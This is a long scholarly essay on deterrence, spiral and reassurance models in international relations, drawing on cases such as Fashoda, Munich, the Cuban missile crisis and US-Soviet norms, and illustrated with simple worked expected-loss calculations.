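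If the challenger opens by demanding 0.8, a defender that accepts loses 0.3. A defender that refuses must spend an extra 0.1 on arms. A rich challenger will outbuild it and take 0.4 anyway, while a poor one cannot, so the border will stay where it is. If *q* is the chance that the challenger is rich, a defender that refuses loses 0.1 + 0.4*q* on average, which is less than 0.3 whenever *q* is below one half. A sceptical defender therefore refuses, and if the challenger is in fact rich, an arms race follows.

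The race wastes money, but it shows what each side can afford. By the time either side could attack, both know the balance of strength and can find a division that each prefers to war, so war never happens in Kydd's model. If the defender had known the challenger's wealth from the beginning, the two would have agreed on a division without racing first.

Kydd concludes that states find it hardest to agree on arms limits when they most need them, during a dispute in which they are unsure of each other's strength. He also concludes that arms races, though they happen in tense times, do not necessarily make war more likely and may make it less likely. A treaty that stopped a race early could leave both sides still unsure of each other's strength.

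The peaceful outcome depends on the states being able to divide what they are disputing. In a 2005 model by Branislav Slantchev, they cannot divide the territory, and the defender does not know how much the challenger values it. Mutual arming can then end in war. The danger comes from challengers who value the territory moderately. They want it enough that the defender's weapons do not deter them, but not enough to pay for a build-up that would make the defender give way.

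### Fashoda, 1898

In July 1898 a small French expedition under Jean-Baptiste Marchand reached Fashoda, on the upper Nile in what is now South Sudan. General Herbert Kitchener arrived in September with a far larger Anglo-Egyptian force. The British government refused to negotiate over Fashoda while the French were there. The Royal Navy mobilised for war, and France backed down.

Britain's firmness made France back down at Fashoda in 1898 without starting a spiral. The French were furious, but six years later the two countries settled their colonial quarrels in the Entente Cordiale. This counts against the view that threats always make a rival more hostile.

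Fashoda gives less support to the rest of the deterrence model. Britain made no concession, so we can't know whether the French would have taken one as an invitation to ask for more. France also had a weaker navy and a more dangerous enemy in Germany, and its foreign minister, Théophile Delcassé, complained that his side had only arguments while the British had troops. A rival in that position would probably back down whatever it thought of Britain's general resolve.

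The premise that credibility carries over from one dispute to another is the weakest of all. In 1895 President Grover Cleveland intervened in a border dispute between Venezuela and British Guiana, threatening to resist Britain by every means in his power, and Britain agreed to arbitration. Treisman points out that the French had watched Britain give way to the Americans and still did not expect it to give way to them on the Nile.

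### Britain and Hitler, 1936–1939

The deterrence model owes its popularity to a different case, the appeasement of Nazi Germany in the 1930s. German troops marched into the demilitarised Rhineland in March 1936, and Britain and France did not use force to remove them. Germany annexed Austria in March 1938. At Munich that September, Britain and France agreed that Germany should have the Sudetenland, the largely German-speaking border region of Czechoslovakia, which Hitler had called his last territorial demand in Europe. Six months later he occupied Prague. Britain then promised to defend Poland, and he invaded it anyway. The defence analyst Jeffrey Record judges that no historical event has had more influence than this appeasement on American decisions about using force since 1945.

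The Munich agreement seems to show both of the mistakes the model describes. The British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, came home promising "peace for our time". In August 1939, according to notes of the meeting, Hitler told his generals that he had seen his enemies at Munich and that they were little worms.

Jervis gives a more complicated account of the second mistake. In his view, Hitler did expect Britain and France to fight in September 1939, but doubted that they would keep fighting once Poland had fallen, because he thought Britain had enough in common with Germany to make peace. British leaders were so sure of their own determination that they hardly considered that their record could suggest to Berlin a willingness to sacrifice friends. If Jervis is right, Britain needed to convince Hitler that it would keep fighting after Poland's defeat, not just that it would enter the war.

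Some scholars deny that the British made the first mistake. Ripsman and Levy (2008), in *Wishful Thinking or Buying Time?*, distinguish three reasons for appeasing: to resolve a rival's grievances, to calm a lesser threat so as to concentrate on a greater one, and to buy time to rearm or find allies. They argue that Britain appeased mainly to buy time. In their account, British leaders understood the Nazi menace and did not expect concessions to prevent an eventual war. They thought the balance of power had already shifted in Germany's favour by the time of the Rhineland crisis, and that rearmament would shift it back by the end of the decade.

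There is good evidence that British leaders felt overstretched. Treisman quotes the chiefs of staff, who warned in December 1937 that they could not foresee a time when Britain would be strong enough to fight Germany, Italy and Japan at once. As early as 1934, Chamberlain had urged the cabinet to spend less on the empire and more on an air force that could deter Hitler, and had suggested no longer defending the naval base at Singapore, but he lost that argument. A government can worry about its weakness and also hope for a lasting settlement, though, and Chamberlain's phrase "peace for our time" suggests that he wanted more than another year to build aircraft. *When states appease* adds another motive for appeasement, that Chamberlain had strong party and electoral reasons to spend money at home. Barros, Imlay and colleagues (2009) continue the debate directly with Ripsman and Levy in *Correspondence*.

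Buying time also makes sense only if the buyer gains more from the delay than the rival does. Britain used the year after Munich to build modern fighters and extend its radar chain. Germany got the Czech border fortifications without a fight, then the rest of the Czech army's equipment and a large arms industry. These gains were cumulative, since Germany used Czech-built tanks against France in 1940.

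### Does backing down damage a state's reputation?

In *The Credibility of Power*, Press (2004) found that German leaders in the crises of the 1930s judged British and French threats by the military balance, not by whether the two countries had kept earlier commitments. They believed the threats when the balance favoured the Allies and dismissed them when it favoured Germany. The study tested whether Britain's worst loss at Munich was its reputation for resolve, as most believers in the model would say. In a 2005 book Press added American decisions in the Cold War and again concluded that leaders in a crisis look at present power and present stakes.

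If Press is right, Munich still did harm, but by making Germany stronger. The policy lesson would then be that a state can safely concede things that add nothing to a rival's power.

Other scholars had already found little evidence that reputations matter. Ted Hopf reported that Soviet leaders drew no conclusions about Europe or East Asia from what the United States did in less important regions. Jonathan Mercer used psychology to argue that adversaries attribute a retreat to circumstances, so backing down does not make a state look irresolute. He thought a state could gain a reputation for toughness, because adversaries dislike tough behaviour and attribute it to the state's character.

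Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo (2015), in *Revisiting Reputation*, think these critics looked for reputation's effects in the wrong place. Press treated reputation and interests as competing explanations, but when a state backs down, others infer that it has little interest in the matter. Leaders may later say "the British don't care about those islands" without mentioning how they came to think so. By the time a crisis begins, they have already taken the past into account and are watching troop movements. The effect of reputation should appear earlier, when they decide whether to start a dispute.

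One example is Argentina's invasion of the Falkland Islands in 1982. Argentina's foreign minister, Nicanor Costa Méndez, had concluded from Suez in 1956 and from Rhodesia that Britain dealt with colonial problems by negotiating. Argentine leaders discussed this record before the invasion. A historian who read only the papers from the crisis that followed would find no direct evidence that Britain's record mattered.

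To test the idea, Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo used a data set of 2,332 militarised disputes between 1816 and 2001, ranging from threats of force to wars. They counted a country as having a bad reputation if it had yielded in a dispute without using force, and a good one if it had fought and won. Both kinds of reputation had full weight in the following year and declined to zero over ten years. They then examined how likely other countries were to start a new dispute with that country.

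| Comparison | Risk of a new challenge |
|---|---|
| Yielded last year, against not in ten years | more than 2.5 times as high |
| The same, allowing for how many disputes the country gets into | more than twice as high |
| The same, leaving out the country it yielded to | about 60 percent higher |
| Yielded over territory last year, new challenge over territory | more than 15 times as high |
| No victory in ten years, against a victory last year | 50 percent higher |

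The effect of backing down persisted even after the leader who had yielded was replaced. It was smaller than the effect of many conventional measures, such as relative power, but slightly larger than the difference between a pair of full democracies and a pair of countries that includes a full autocracy.

These are correlations, and a country that yields may be vulnerable in ways that other governments can see but the data don't capture. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo controlled for military capabilities, alliances, distance and type of government, and the effect remained when they compared each pair of countries only with itself over time. The result for victories is less certain, since it disappears without a control for how often a country gets into disputes. In any given year, one country is also very unlikely to start a dispute with another, so even double the risk is still small.

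Even taken at face value, the numbers support a weaker premise than the one in the deterrence model. Yielding over other matters had a far smaller effect on territorial challenges than yielding over territory did, and the smaller effect fell just short of statistical significance. So a government that gives up one disputed island has reason to worry about its other islands, but much less reason to worry about a trade dispute or a distant alliance.

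Evidence from outside interstate disputes points the same way. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo mention in *When the world's at stake* (War on the Rocks) that governments that make concessions to separatist rebels face more challenges than those that hold firm. More recent research has shifted from whether reputations exist to how leaders acquire them. Danielle Lupton argued in a 2020 book that leaders acquire reputations separate from their country's. Goldfien, Joseph and McManus argue in *The Domestic Sources of International Reputation* that leaders' choices at home may shape foreigners' expectations of them as much as their foreign policy does. A concession abroad would then be only one of several things a rival uses to judge a leader.

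### When giving way to one rival deters another

A state that cares about its reputation can still be right to appease. Machiavelli warned against yielding to threats, but he added that the warning applies to a ruler with one enemy, and that a ruler with several should give some possessions to one of them. Treisman turned this advice into a model.

He starts with the standard argument for fighting. Suppose an empire expects a payment of 1 from each of two provinces. A revolt costs each side 0.5 if the empire fights, and only a strong empire can win and collect the payment. The provinces think there is a 70 percent chance that the empire is strong. If a weak empire lets the first province go, the second sees that it is weak and stops paying. If the weak empire fights and the second province sees only that it fought, revolting still carries a 70 percent chance of losing 1.5. The expected loss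 is 1.05, so the second province prefers to pay 1. The weak empire has spent 0.5 on a war it could not win but kept the second province's payment of 1.

Now suppose the first war uses up the army. A strong empire that fights collects 1 and spends 0.5, but it cannot stop the second province from leaving, so it ends up with 0.5. If it lets the first province go, its army is intact, the second province pays, and it ends up with 1. Strong empires will therefore give way too, so giving way is no longer a sign of weakness.

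In Treisman's full model, appeasing the first challenger is the only equilibrium when fighting is very costly, and also when the stakes are very low or very high. Counterintuitively, the case for appeasing the first challenger is stronger when the next one is more warlike.

His main historical example is Britain around 1900. After conceding to the United States over Venezuela, Britain also conceded over a Central American canal and the Alaskan border, while the Boer War tied down 300,000 of its troops in South Africa. The American demands did not grow into a threat to Britain itself, although a believer in the deterrence model might say that three in a row are what one should expect. A Philadelphia newspaper wrote in 1896 that no American had dreamed of attributing British moderation to cowardice.

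Spain under Philip IV did the opposite. In 1635 his chief minister, the Count-Duke of Olivares, predicted that if Milan, Flanders or Germany fell, the rest of the monarchy would follow, and Spain fought almost everywhere to protect its reputation. Its war in Italy drained money from the Spanish army in the Netherlands, whose funding fell from 39 million florins in 1621–25 to 29 million in 1626–30. Although the war should have impressed the Dutch, they captured the Spanish treasure fleet in 1628 and occupied part of Brazil in 1630. Treisman picked these two cases to illustrate his argument, not to test it, but Spain's experience is hard to reconcile with the idea that fighting for reputation always works.

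### Challengers who act from weakness

Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein disputed deterrence theorists' assumption that aggressors look for opportunities and act when they find one. They studied ten cases in which deterrence had failed, and in most of them they found leaders who felt trapped by political trouble at home or a worsening position abroad. These leaders challenged a commitment even when the defender had made it clearly and had the means and the will to keep it. They decided that they had to act, then persuaded themselves that the challenge would work. Because threats can make such leaders more desperate, Lebow and Stein wanted governments to use reassurance as well as threats.

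Egypt is their best example. In 1969 its leaders could neither accept Israel's occupation of the Sinai nor retake the territory by force. They began a war of attrition, believing both that Israel could not bear many casualties and that it would not escalate to avoid them. Israel responded by bombing deep inside Egypt. Egypt attacked again in 1973, but Stein found that its leaders had not misjudged Israel's resolve that time.

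Defenders of deterrence often reply that the threats in such cases were badly made. In 1989, Christopher Achen and Duncan Snidal raised a more serious problem: studying only deterrence's failures cannot show how well it works. In a hypothetical group of 100 leaders tempted to attack, 80 are opportunists and 20 are desperate. Threats stop 76 of the opportunists and 14 of the desperate, leaving ten wars, six of them started by desperate leaders. A researcher who studied only those wars would conclude that aggressors are mostly desperate and that threats do little to stop them, even though threats had stopped 90 of the 100 leaders, including most of the desperate ones.

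Lebow accepted that conclusions drawn only from deterrence failures were tentative. He and Stein had chosen failures because they are easier to find than successes. A war leaves archives and inquiries, while a leader who decides not to attack may leave no record. Their sample therefore shows that desperate challengers exist, but not how common they are. It also shows that the usual advice to make threats more credible may not help against such challengers, since Egypt's leaders attacked in 1973 even though they already believed that Israel would fight.

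## The conditional view: fitting policy to the type of rival

Jervis concluded that the spiral and deterrence models suit different rivals. On the conditional view, a government should therefore choose its policy to fit the rival it faces. Glaser developed this idea into a scheme in 1992 and found that it needed more than two types of rival.

### Four kinds of rival

Glaser separates two questions that people often confuse. The first is whether the rival is greedy, meaning it would take risks to expand even if it felt perfectly safe. The second is whether it is insecure, meaning it fears for what it already has. A state can be greedy, insecure, both or neither, which gives four types.

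| | Secure | Insecure |
|---|---|---|
| **Not greedy** | Do little, and avoid frightening it | Reassure it with defensive forces, restraint and arms agreements (spiral model) |
| **Greedy** | Deter it with military strength and shows of resolve (deterrence model) | Deter it and reassure it at the same time |

A secure state with no greed is hardly a rival, and most mistakes a defender makes in dealing with it do little harm. Such a state may still become afraid if the defender arms heavily enough.

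Glaser chose "greedy" over "expansionist" because "expansionist" leaves out why a state wants to expand. He also avoided "status quo power" because a state that is content with what it has may still go on the offensive to protect it, as the French government wanted to in 1799. Reassuring such a state therefore does not mean disarming.

Real states fall between the cells because greed and insecurity both come in degrees. It's also unclear whether a country that sees a small threat to its vital interests is more or less insecure than one that sees a large threat to minor interests. Glaser raises this problem but sets it aside to keep the scheme simple.

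A state's type can even depend on its neighbours. In *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997), Glaser points out that a state seeking only security may want a greedy neighbour's territory, because taking it would make the state safer. The state would then have the preferences of a prisoner's dilemma instead of a stag hunt. Some game theorists objected that a player's payoffs should not change with its opponent, and Glaser accepted that a better version would need a game with several rounds.

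Glaser, in *Rational Theory of International Politics*, makes strategy depend on a state's military capabilities as well as its own motives and what it knows about its rival's motives. Two governments facing the same greedy rival could then reasonably choose different policies if one can defend itself cheaply and the other can't.

### The insecure greedy state

Glaser considers the insecure greedy state the most important type that the two original models miss. Firm policies discourage it from acting on its ambition but also make it more afraid, which can make it harder to deter. Restraint reduces that fear but encourages the state to act on its ambition. Even if it were certain that its neighbours wanted only security, it would still be inclined to expand.

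In *Fear Factor* (Foreign Affairs, 2024), Glaser argues that America's main rivals are probably of this type. He suggests that Russia had designs on Ukraine well before NATO moved toward admitting it, and that NATO's expansion then made Russia feel insecure as well. If so, the West probably never had a good way to prevent the invasion. Giving up expansion might only have delayed it, while admitting Ukraine would have made Russia less secure. NATO said in 2008 that Ukraine would become a member one day, but then didn't admit it. Glaser thinks this may have been the worst choice, because it could frighten Russia without doing enough to deter it.

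Greed and fear can also have a common source. A government that is bad at examining its own policies may justify a conquest as self-defence and come to believe it. Or it may fail to see that its own aggression caused other states to ally against it, and so regard their alliance as an unprovoked threat. German complaints of encirclement before 1914 may have been partly of this kind. For the same reason, Glaser argues that evidence that Germany wanted war is not enough to refute the spiral model. A critic would also have to show that Germany did not want war because it felt insecure.

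This category is risky because it can explain anything. An analyst can blame greed when a mixed state attacks after a concession and fear when it attacks after a threat. The label is useful only if the analyst can estimate roughly how much of each motive is present. Glaser's account of Ukraine does commit him to the specific claim that NATO's restraint would have delayed the war but not prevented it, though nobody can now test this.

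The political scientist Randall Schweller makes a more basic objection, that there is no security dilemma once a greedy state exists, because its greed causes the conflict. That seems too strong, because a greedy state can also be afraid and may attack sooner as a result, just as a burglar who fears the householder's gun may shoot sooner.

### Factions inside the rival

People within a government may also disagree about how dangerous the other side is, which foreigners easily overlook. Jervis (1968) proposed in *Hypotheses on Misperception* that leaders generally see other states as more centralised and coordinated than those states really are, partly because leaders see only the finished policy and not the bargaining behind it.

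Most accounts of reassurance assume that it works by changing minds. Glaser adds that a defender can also change a rival's policy by influencing which faction makes it, even if nobody in the rival's government changes their mind. Suppose hard-liners in that government say the defender is hostile and respects only strength, while moderates say it would leave their country alone. If the defender announces a new missile, the hard-liners can cite it when the government next divides up the budget or fills a senior post. If the defender cancels the missile, the moderates have the better evidence.

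A concession can also help hard-liners if it follows a campaign of threats, because they can say that the threats worked. Firmness sometimes helps moderates, who can argue that the defender is only reacting to their own country's earlier build-up. Glaser thinks moderates cannot sustain this argument for long unless the defender soon answers restraint with restraint.

Khrushchev's troop cuts show how hard it is to judge such effects. In January 1960 he announced a cut of 1.2 million men in the Soviet armed forces, which many Soviet officers disliked. He suspended the cuts in July 1961, during the Berlin crisis and after President Kennedy had increased American military spending. American arming may have undercut a Soviet reformer, though the historian William Taubman argued that American policy was correct, given how belligerently Khrushchev was behaving. Khrushchev wanted a smaller army but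 also threatened the West over Berlin, so he does not fit neatly into either faction.

Some policies are meant to change the balance of factions directly. The political scientist Jack Snyder suggested in 1989 that talks on conventional arms could help give civilians a larger role in Soviet defence policy. Glaser liked the idea because armed forces tend to favour offensive plans. He was less sure what the United States should do if hard-liners returned to power in Moscow. He expected a tougher American policy to backfire if Russian institutions were bad at weighing evidence about other countries.

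### When sticks work and when carrots do

Van Evera's teaching notes for MIT OpenCourseWare are more practical. He observes that sometimes either threats ("sticks") or inducements ("carrots") will work, and sometimes neither will. Often, though, one works and the other makes things worse, and he lists four conditions that help determine which will work.

1. **The rival's aims and self-image.** Threats are safest when the rival is an aggressor and knows it, because it is then only probing to see whether others have noticed. Some aggressors do not know what they are. Van Evera's example is Germany under Wilhelm II, which in his telling forgot each act of aggression as soon as it was over. Appeasement may be safer with such a state, because it will experience threats as unprovoked.
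2. **The legitimacy of its claims.** Yielding to a claim with no good basis sets a wider precedent than yielding to a fair one. Here too the rival's own opinion matters, since a state that sincerely believes in a bad claim will resent a refusal.
3. **Its strength.** A strong state is likelier to conclude that its threats produced the concession. A weak one is likelier to think that the other side accepted the justice of its case.
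4. **Whether the stakes add to its power.** A concession is more dangerous when the gains are cumulative.

At Munich, three of the four conditions favoured firmness. Hitler knew that his aims went far beyond those he declared, Germany was strong, and the Sudetenland contained the Czech border defences. Only the legitimacy of the claim gave some support to a concession, since Hitler could appeal to self-determination.

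The conditions conflict more in Britain's dispute with the United States over Venezuela in 1895. The United States was strong, which should have made giving way dangerous. But its leaders seem to have believed in their case, and conceding on a jungle border added almost nothing to American power. Britain gave way and came to no harm, which suggests that strength matters less than the other conditions. Van Evera's list includes no rule for weighing the conditions against each other, and a government cannot apply half of them without knowing how the rival sees itself.

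### Weighing the two errors

Governments usually have to act before they know whether a rival is hostile. Jervis thought in 1968 that leaders wrongly see hostility more often than they wrongly see friendship. But he pointed out that they should consider how much harm each error would do as well as how likely it is, and that an unnecessary arms race may be much less harmful than trusting a hostile state.

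Suppose that reassuring a greedy rival costs 12, because it uses the opportunity to seize something valuable, and that threatening a fearful rival costs 4, because it starts an arms race. The right policy costs nothing in either case. If *p* is the chance that the rival is greedy, reassurance costs 12*p* on average and firmness costs 4(1 − *p*). Reassurance is better when

12*p* < 4(1 − *p*), or *p* < 4/(4 + 12) = 25 percent

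A government that is 70 percent sure its rival is merely frightened should therefore stand firm. This differs from assuming the worst, which Glaser criticises in *The Security Dilemma Revisited*. A government that can't tell what a rival's weapons are for has no reason to change its estimate of the rival's motives. Leaders who stand firm because conciliating an aggressor would be too dangerous can still believe that the rival is probably peaceful, and can look for less risky ways to find out.

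Governments can also hedge by keeping reserve forces or insisting on inspections that would reveal cheating early. A greedy rival might then gain much less from their trust. Suppose this reduces the harm of reassuring a greedy rival from 12 to 4. The two errors are then equally harmful, and reassurance is better whenever the chance that the rival is greedy is below 50 percent.

This assumes that the hedge does not worry a fearful rival. If the reserve forces alarm the rival enough to cause a loss of 1, the average losses are as follows.

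| Policy | Fearful rival | Greedy rival | Best when the chance of greed is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reassure without a hedge | 0 | 12 | below 11 percent |
| Reassure with a hedge | 1 | 4 | 11 to 43 percent |
| Stand firm | 4 | 0 | above 43 percent |

The same hedge suits a rival that is both greedy and insecure. Glaser notes that a government that knows its rival has both motives may choose the same policy as one that can't tell which motive its rival has, though for different reasons.

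The calculation assumes that the government chooses only once, so it leaves out what the government could learn from the rival's response. Suppose the chance of greed is 40 percent and no hedge is available. The average loss is 2.4 from firmness and 4.8 from full reassurance. But the government could first try a small concession, losing only 1 if a greedy rival exploits it, and then choose its policy based on the response. If greedy rivals always exploit the trial concession, the average loss is 0.4, far less than from firmness. If half of them behave well to win the bigger concession, the average loss rises to 0.2 × 1 + 0.2 × 12 = 2.6, and standing firm from the start would have been better. The value of a trial concession depends on how well it distinguishes greedy rivals from others.

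The calculation also takes the rival's character as given. It includes only the harm from misjudging the rival, not the harm from having a greedy one. If a government's threats helped hard-liners take power in a neighbouring country, and the government then correctly threatened them, the calculation would show no error in the second round. If policy can change who governs the rival, firmness may do more harm than the 4 in the table, and so may a concession that encourages the hard-liners.

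Glaser adds that the policy most likely to calm a rival is not always the best one overall. If the rival's misperceptions are so severe that war is coming anyway, the defender should concentrate on preparing for it.

### Why a threat needs an assurance

Even a government that has decided to be firm has to offer some reassurance. Schelling observed that a threat such as "stop or I'll shoot" works only if it also implies "and if you do I won't", because someone who expects to be shot either way has no reason to stop.

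Suppose a state is tempted to seize an island worth 3 to it. A rival threatens retaliation that would inflict a loss of 10 on the state, and the state thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the rival would follow through. Seizing the island is then worth 3 − 8 = −5. The state also sees a 30 percent chance that the rival will attack even if the state does nothing, which would inflict the same loss of 10. Holding back is worth −3, so the state holds back to avoid the larger expected loss.

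The rival now tries to strengthen deterrence by sending more bombers to the region. The state becomes 95 percent sure of retaliation, which lowers the value of seizing the island to −6.5. But the bombers also look like preparation for a first strike, so the state now sees a 70 percent chance of being attacked even if it holds back. That lowers the value of holding back to −7, and the state seizes the island. Deterrence failed even though the threat became more credible, because deterrence depends on how much worse off a state expects to be if it attacks than if it holds back.

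This kind of assurance requires much less of the defender than the spiral model does. The defender only has to make its threat conditional, without conceding anything or believing that the rival is frightened. Defense Priorities, an American think tank that favours a restrained foreign policy, lists assurance among the complications of deterrence and criticises hawks for focusing too narrowly on power, resolve and threats.

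### Can a state look tough and harmless at once?

To show resolve, a state has to convince its rival that it cares a great deal about something the rival wants, whereas to reassure, it has to convince the rival that their aims hardly conflict. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, concludes that the two kinds of signal work against each other and that reassurance is harder to make believable.

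He gives three reasons. First, a rising state may behave well today only because it is still weak, so its good behaviour is poor evidence of what it will do later. Its threats are more believable, because it will be even more willing to fight once it is stronger. Second, many reassuring moves leave an honest state more vulnerable, so honest states hesitate to make them, and a dishonest state that also holds back does not stand out. Third, a rival may not know which issue a friendly move is about. A state in a dispute wants others to know what it cares about most, while a state with hostile aims wants its aggressive moves to appear to concern something the other side does not value.

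The American "pivot to Asia" under President Obama illustrates the problem. As China's forces grew, Washington gave more priority to East Asia and moved more forces there. According to Glaser in Foreign Affairs, China thought the existing American forces were sufficient for their stated purposes, so it took the increase as a sign of hostility.

Yoder thinks a state can sometimes send both signals. It can be stubborn about one issue and accommodating about others. It can also present itself as moderately ambitious, determined enough to fight for the island but content to stop there. Presenting itself this way is worthwhile when control of the island would shift the balance of power, because the rival might otherwise fight now to avoid larger demands later. The state must also be moderate enough that it would rather limit its demands than fight.

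Another option is to build defensive forces. A state that spends heavily on fortifications, mines and short-range anti-aircraft missiles shows that it will fight for what it has, while gaining little ability to conquer others. This follows from Jervis's 1978 argument that the security dilemma eases when others can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. In the 1980s, advocates of "nonprovocative defence" proposed such forces. A country with distant allies can do something similar by stationing defensive troops on their territory.

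Even a peaceful state might want offensive weapons. Attack may be much easier than defence, or the state may have allies to protect, need to recover ground lost early in a war, or think that the threat of a counterattack deters better. It can also be hard to say which weapons are defensive. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 largely banned weapons that shoot down incoming missiles, because a superpower that could block retaliation might be more willing to strike first.

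Taiwan is the hardest case for this solution. Defensive forces reassure a rival only if it accepts the boundary they defend, and China considers Taiwan part of its own territory. Missiles that could only sink an invasion fleet would still alarm Beijing, because they would reduce its ability to coerce Taiwan and might make Taiwan more willing to declare independence. Glaser concludes that the United States has only bad options there, since strengthening its commitment would risk a major war and ending it might invite an invasion.

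Rosato doubts that the difference between offence and defence explains much about great powers, which in his theory nearly always compete. Relations between the United States and China could support either scholar's view. Glaser thinks that the Pacific Ocean, the size of both countries and their nuclear weapons make their homelands so safe that they should have little trouble avoiding a security competition, and he attributes much of the danger to the dispute over Taiwan. If Rosato's theory is right, we should expect them to compete even if that dispute were settled.

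## The case for reassurance and its main strategies

A government that decides its rival is frightened can try to reassure it. Lebow and Stein made the best-known case for reassurance, and Stein later listed strategies for it, ranging from quietly cancelling a deployment to addressing the enemy's parliament.

### Opportunity and need

In *Beyond Deterrence* (1987), Lebow and Stein distinguished two motives for challenging an opponent, opportunity and need. The trapped leaders in their cases of failed deterrence, described earlier, acted from need because they were trying to escape a loss. A threat can stop an opportunist by making the harm from an attack outweigh the gain, but it has less effect on a leader who expects disaster from doing nothing.

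Lebow and Stein counted India's 1971 attack on Pakistan as opportunism, along with the Iraqi attack on Iran in 1980 and the Israeli one on Lebanon two years later. They accepted that most challenges mix the two motives. Iraq, for instance, saw that Iran was in disarray but also feared that the Iranian revolution would spread.

Need is broader than the insecurity in Glaser's scheme. Egypt wanted the Sinai back after 1967, and an Israeli promise not to attack could not have satisfied it. Lebow and Stein therefore argue that a defender should show both that it means no harm and that it is interested in other ways of settling the dispute, so that force looks worse by comparison.

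The Cuban missile crisis is their most striking example of a warning that may have backfired. In 1961 American satellites showed that the Soviet Union had very few long-range missiles. Hoping to curb Nikita Khrushchev's threats over Berlin, the Kennedy administration had Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defense, let Moscow know this in a speech that October. Soviet missiles took a long time to prepare for launch, so they were safe only while the Americans did not know where they were. If the Americans could count the missiles, they could probably destroy them in a first strike. Better missiles would take years to build, but the shorter-range ones the Soviet Union already had could reach the United States from Cuba.

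At a meeting in 1987, three well-connected Soviet participants told former American officials that Khrushchev had wanted to protect Cuba from invasion, repair the nuclear imbalance and gain equal standing with the United States. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defense secretary, was surprised that anyone in Moscow had feared an invasion. He said Washington had thought its covert operations against Cuba "terribly ineffective", while the Soviets had found them "ominous". None of the three mentioned Gilpatric's speech, so its part in the decision to send missiles to Cuba is uncertain. Their testimony is better evidence that Moscow was frightened by American policy as a whole than that it was frightened by the speech. Khrushchev had also been threatening the West over Berlin since 1958.

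Lebow and Stein also think that need makes leaders poor listeners. They draw on the psychologists Irving Janis and Leon Mann, who argued that people with no good option often settle on the least bad one, exaggerate its advantages and ignore warnings. Subordinates notice what a leader wants to hear and report accordingly. Lebow found this pattern in Germany in 1914, in the United States before China entered the Korean War in 1950, and in India before its border war with China in 1962. If he is right, a threat works best before a government has committed itself, and strengthening the threat afterwards may achieve little.

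States can combine reassurance with deterrence. Kennedy ended the missile crisis with a naval blockade and the threat of an attack, but he also promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. Khrushchev could then withdraw without expecting new demands to follow. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, argue that scholars have neglected the role of assurances in coercion. Pauly (2025), in *Deterrence, Reassurance and the North Korean Nuclear Standoff*, thinks people's instincts mislead them about reassurance because it feels like comforting the enemy.

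Stein's 1991 article, *Reassurance in International Conflict Management*, covers restraint, norms of competition, limited security regimes, irrevocable commitments and reciprocal concessions.

### Restraint

A government shows restraint when it forgoes a move that a rival would find threatening. Restraint requires no negotiation, so even leaders who cannot risk being seen talking to the enemy can try it. But the rival has to notice that the government held back and work out why.

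In the winter of 1986–87, India held a huge military exercise near its border with Pakistan. Pakistan moved armoured reserves toward the Indian state of Punjab, and India sent more troops to the border. Both governments then held back, and in February they agreed to withdraw sector by sector. Kai He's Toda Peace Institute report *US-China Reassurance* (2025) credits mutual restraint with easing tensions for several months, but the dispute was not settled.

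Israel tried reassurance in May 1967, with worse results. To avoid provoking its neighbours, it kept heavy weapons out of its Independence Day parade in Jerusalem. Some Arab observers concluded that the missing tanks must be on the Syrian border, as a false Soviet report had claimed. Egypt moved its army into the Sinai and told the United Nations peacekeepers to leave. Israel called up reserves but did not attack, and on 22 May its prime minister, Levi Eshkol, told parliament that Israel had no aggressive plans and proposed that both sides pull back. That night President Gamal Abdel Nasser announced that he was closing the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships. Israel had said it would treat a closure as an act of war, and it attacked two weeks later.

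Israeli caution may have encouraged Nasser, though he had decided on the closure before Eshkol spoke. Many people have concluded that it convinced him Israel was afraid to fight, but Stein, in *The Turning Point*, puts more weight on pressure from Egypt's allies. She argues that Egyptian leaders first wanted to act and then adjusted their estimate of the military balance to fit that wish. A leader who reasons this way can find signs of weakness in almost anything, so the case shows the danger of an observer's bias as much as the danger of restraint.

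Fear of looking weak can also push a government to provoke an adversary. American officials thought the missiles planned for Turkey were obsolete and likely to alarm Moscow. Kennedy sent them anyway because he worried that Khrushchev would take a cancellation as a lack of resolve. Fedor Burlatsky, a Soviet participant in the 1987 meeting, believed that these missiles gave Khrushchev the idea of putting his own in Cuba.

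Restraint also has to be consistent. Khrushchev visited President Eisenhower at Camp David in 1959 and staked his reputation at home on better relations. Eisenhower then authorised one more U-2 spy flight over the Soviet Union to check whether it had deployed its new long-range missiles. Soviet forces shot the plane down two weeks before a summit in Paris, which Khrushchev then wrecked, partly to protect himself from hard-liners.

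### Rules that held and rules that did not

Norms of competition make a rival's conduct easier to predict, so a government has less reason to prepare for the worst. They work only if both sides understand them the same way and can control their own forces and allies.

Washington and Moscow had a tacit norm of this kind in the Middle East. Each accepted that the other might intervene to save an ally from total defeat, and that it should restrain its own ally before this happened. In October 1973, Israeli forces surrounded an Egyptian army after a ceasefire, and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, warned that he might send troops. The United States put its forces on alert to deter him. It also pressed Israel to stop and told Moscow it was applying this pressure. The crisis passed, but Stein thinks it is hard to separate the effects of the threat and the reassurance.

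A written agreement doesn't guarantee a shared understanding. In May 1972, Brezhnev and President Nixon signed the Basic Principles of Relations, which rejected efforts to gain advantages at the other's expense. The text did not define an advantage or specify where the rule applied. Soviet leaders valued it as American recognition that they were equals, with a right to help settle major conflicts. American leaders hoped it would limit Soviet activity in poorer countries. When the Soviet Union backed Cuban intervention in Angola in 1975, many Americans thought Moscow had broken its word. Soviet leaders saw no breach, and they resented that Washington had shut them out of Middle East diplomacy. The Basic Principles may have been worse than no agreement, because each government now felt betrayed as well as threatened.

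Four days before the Basic Principles, the two countries had signed the Incidents at Sea agreement. Their warships and aircraft had been harassing each other for years, and in 1967 an American destroyer collided with Soviet warships on two successive days in the Sea of Japan. The agreement told captains and pilots what to do:

- keep clear of the other side's formations;
- do not aim guns or missile launchers at its ships in mock attacks;
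- do not shine searchlights at a ship's bridge;
- signal before manoeuvring close by.

Naval attachés handled complaints, and officers from both navies met every year to go through them.

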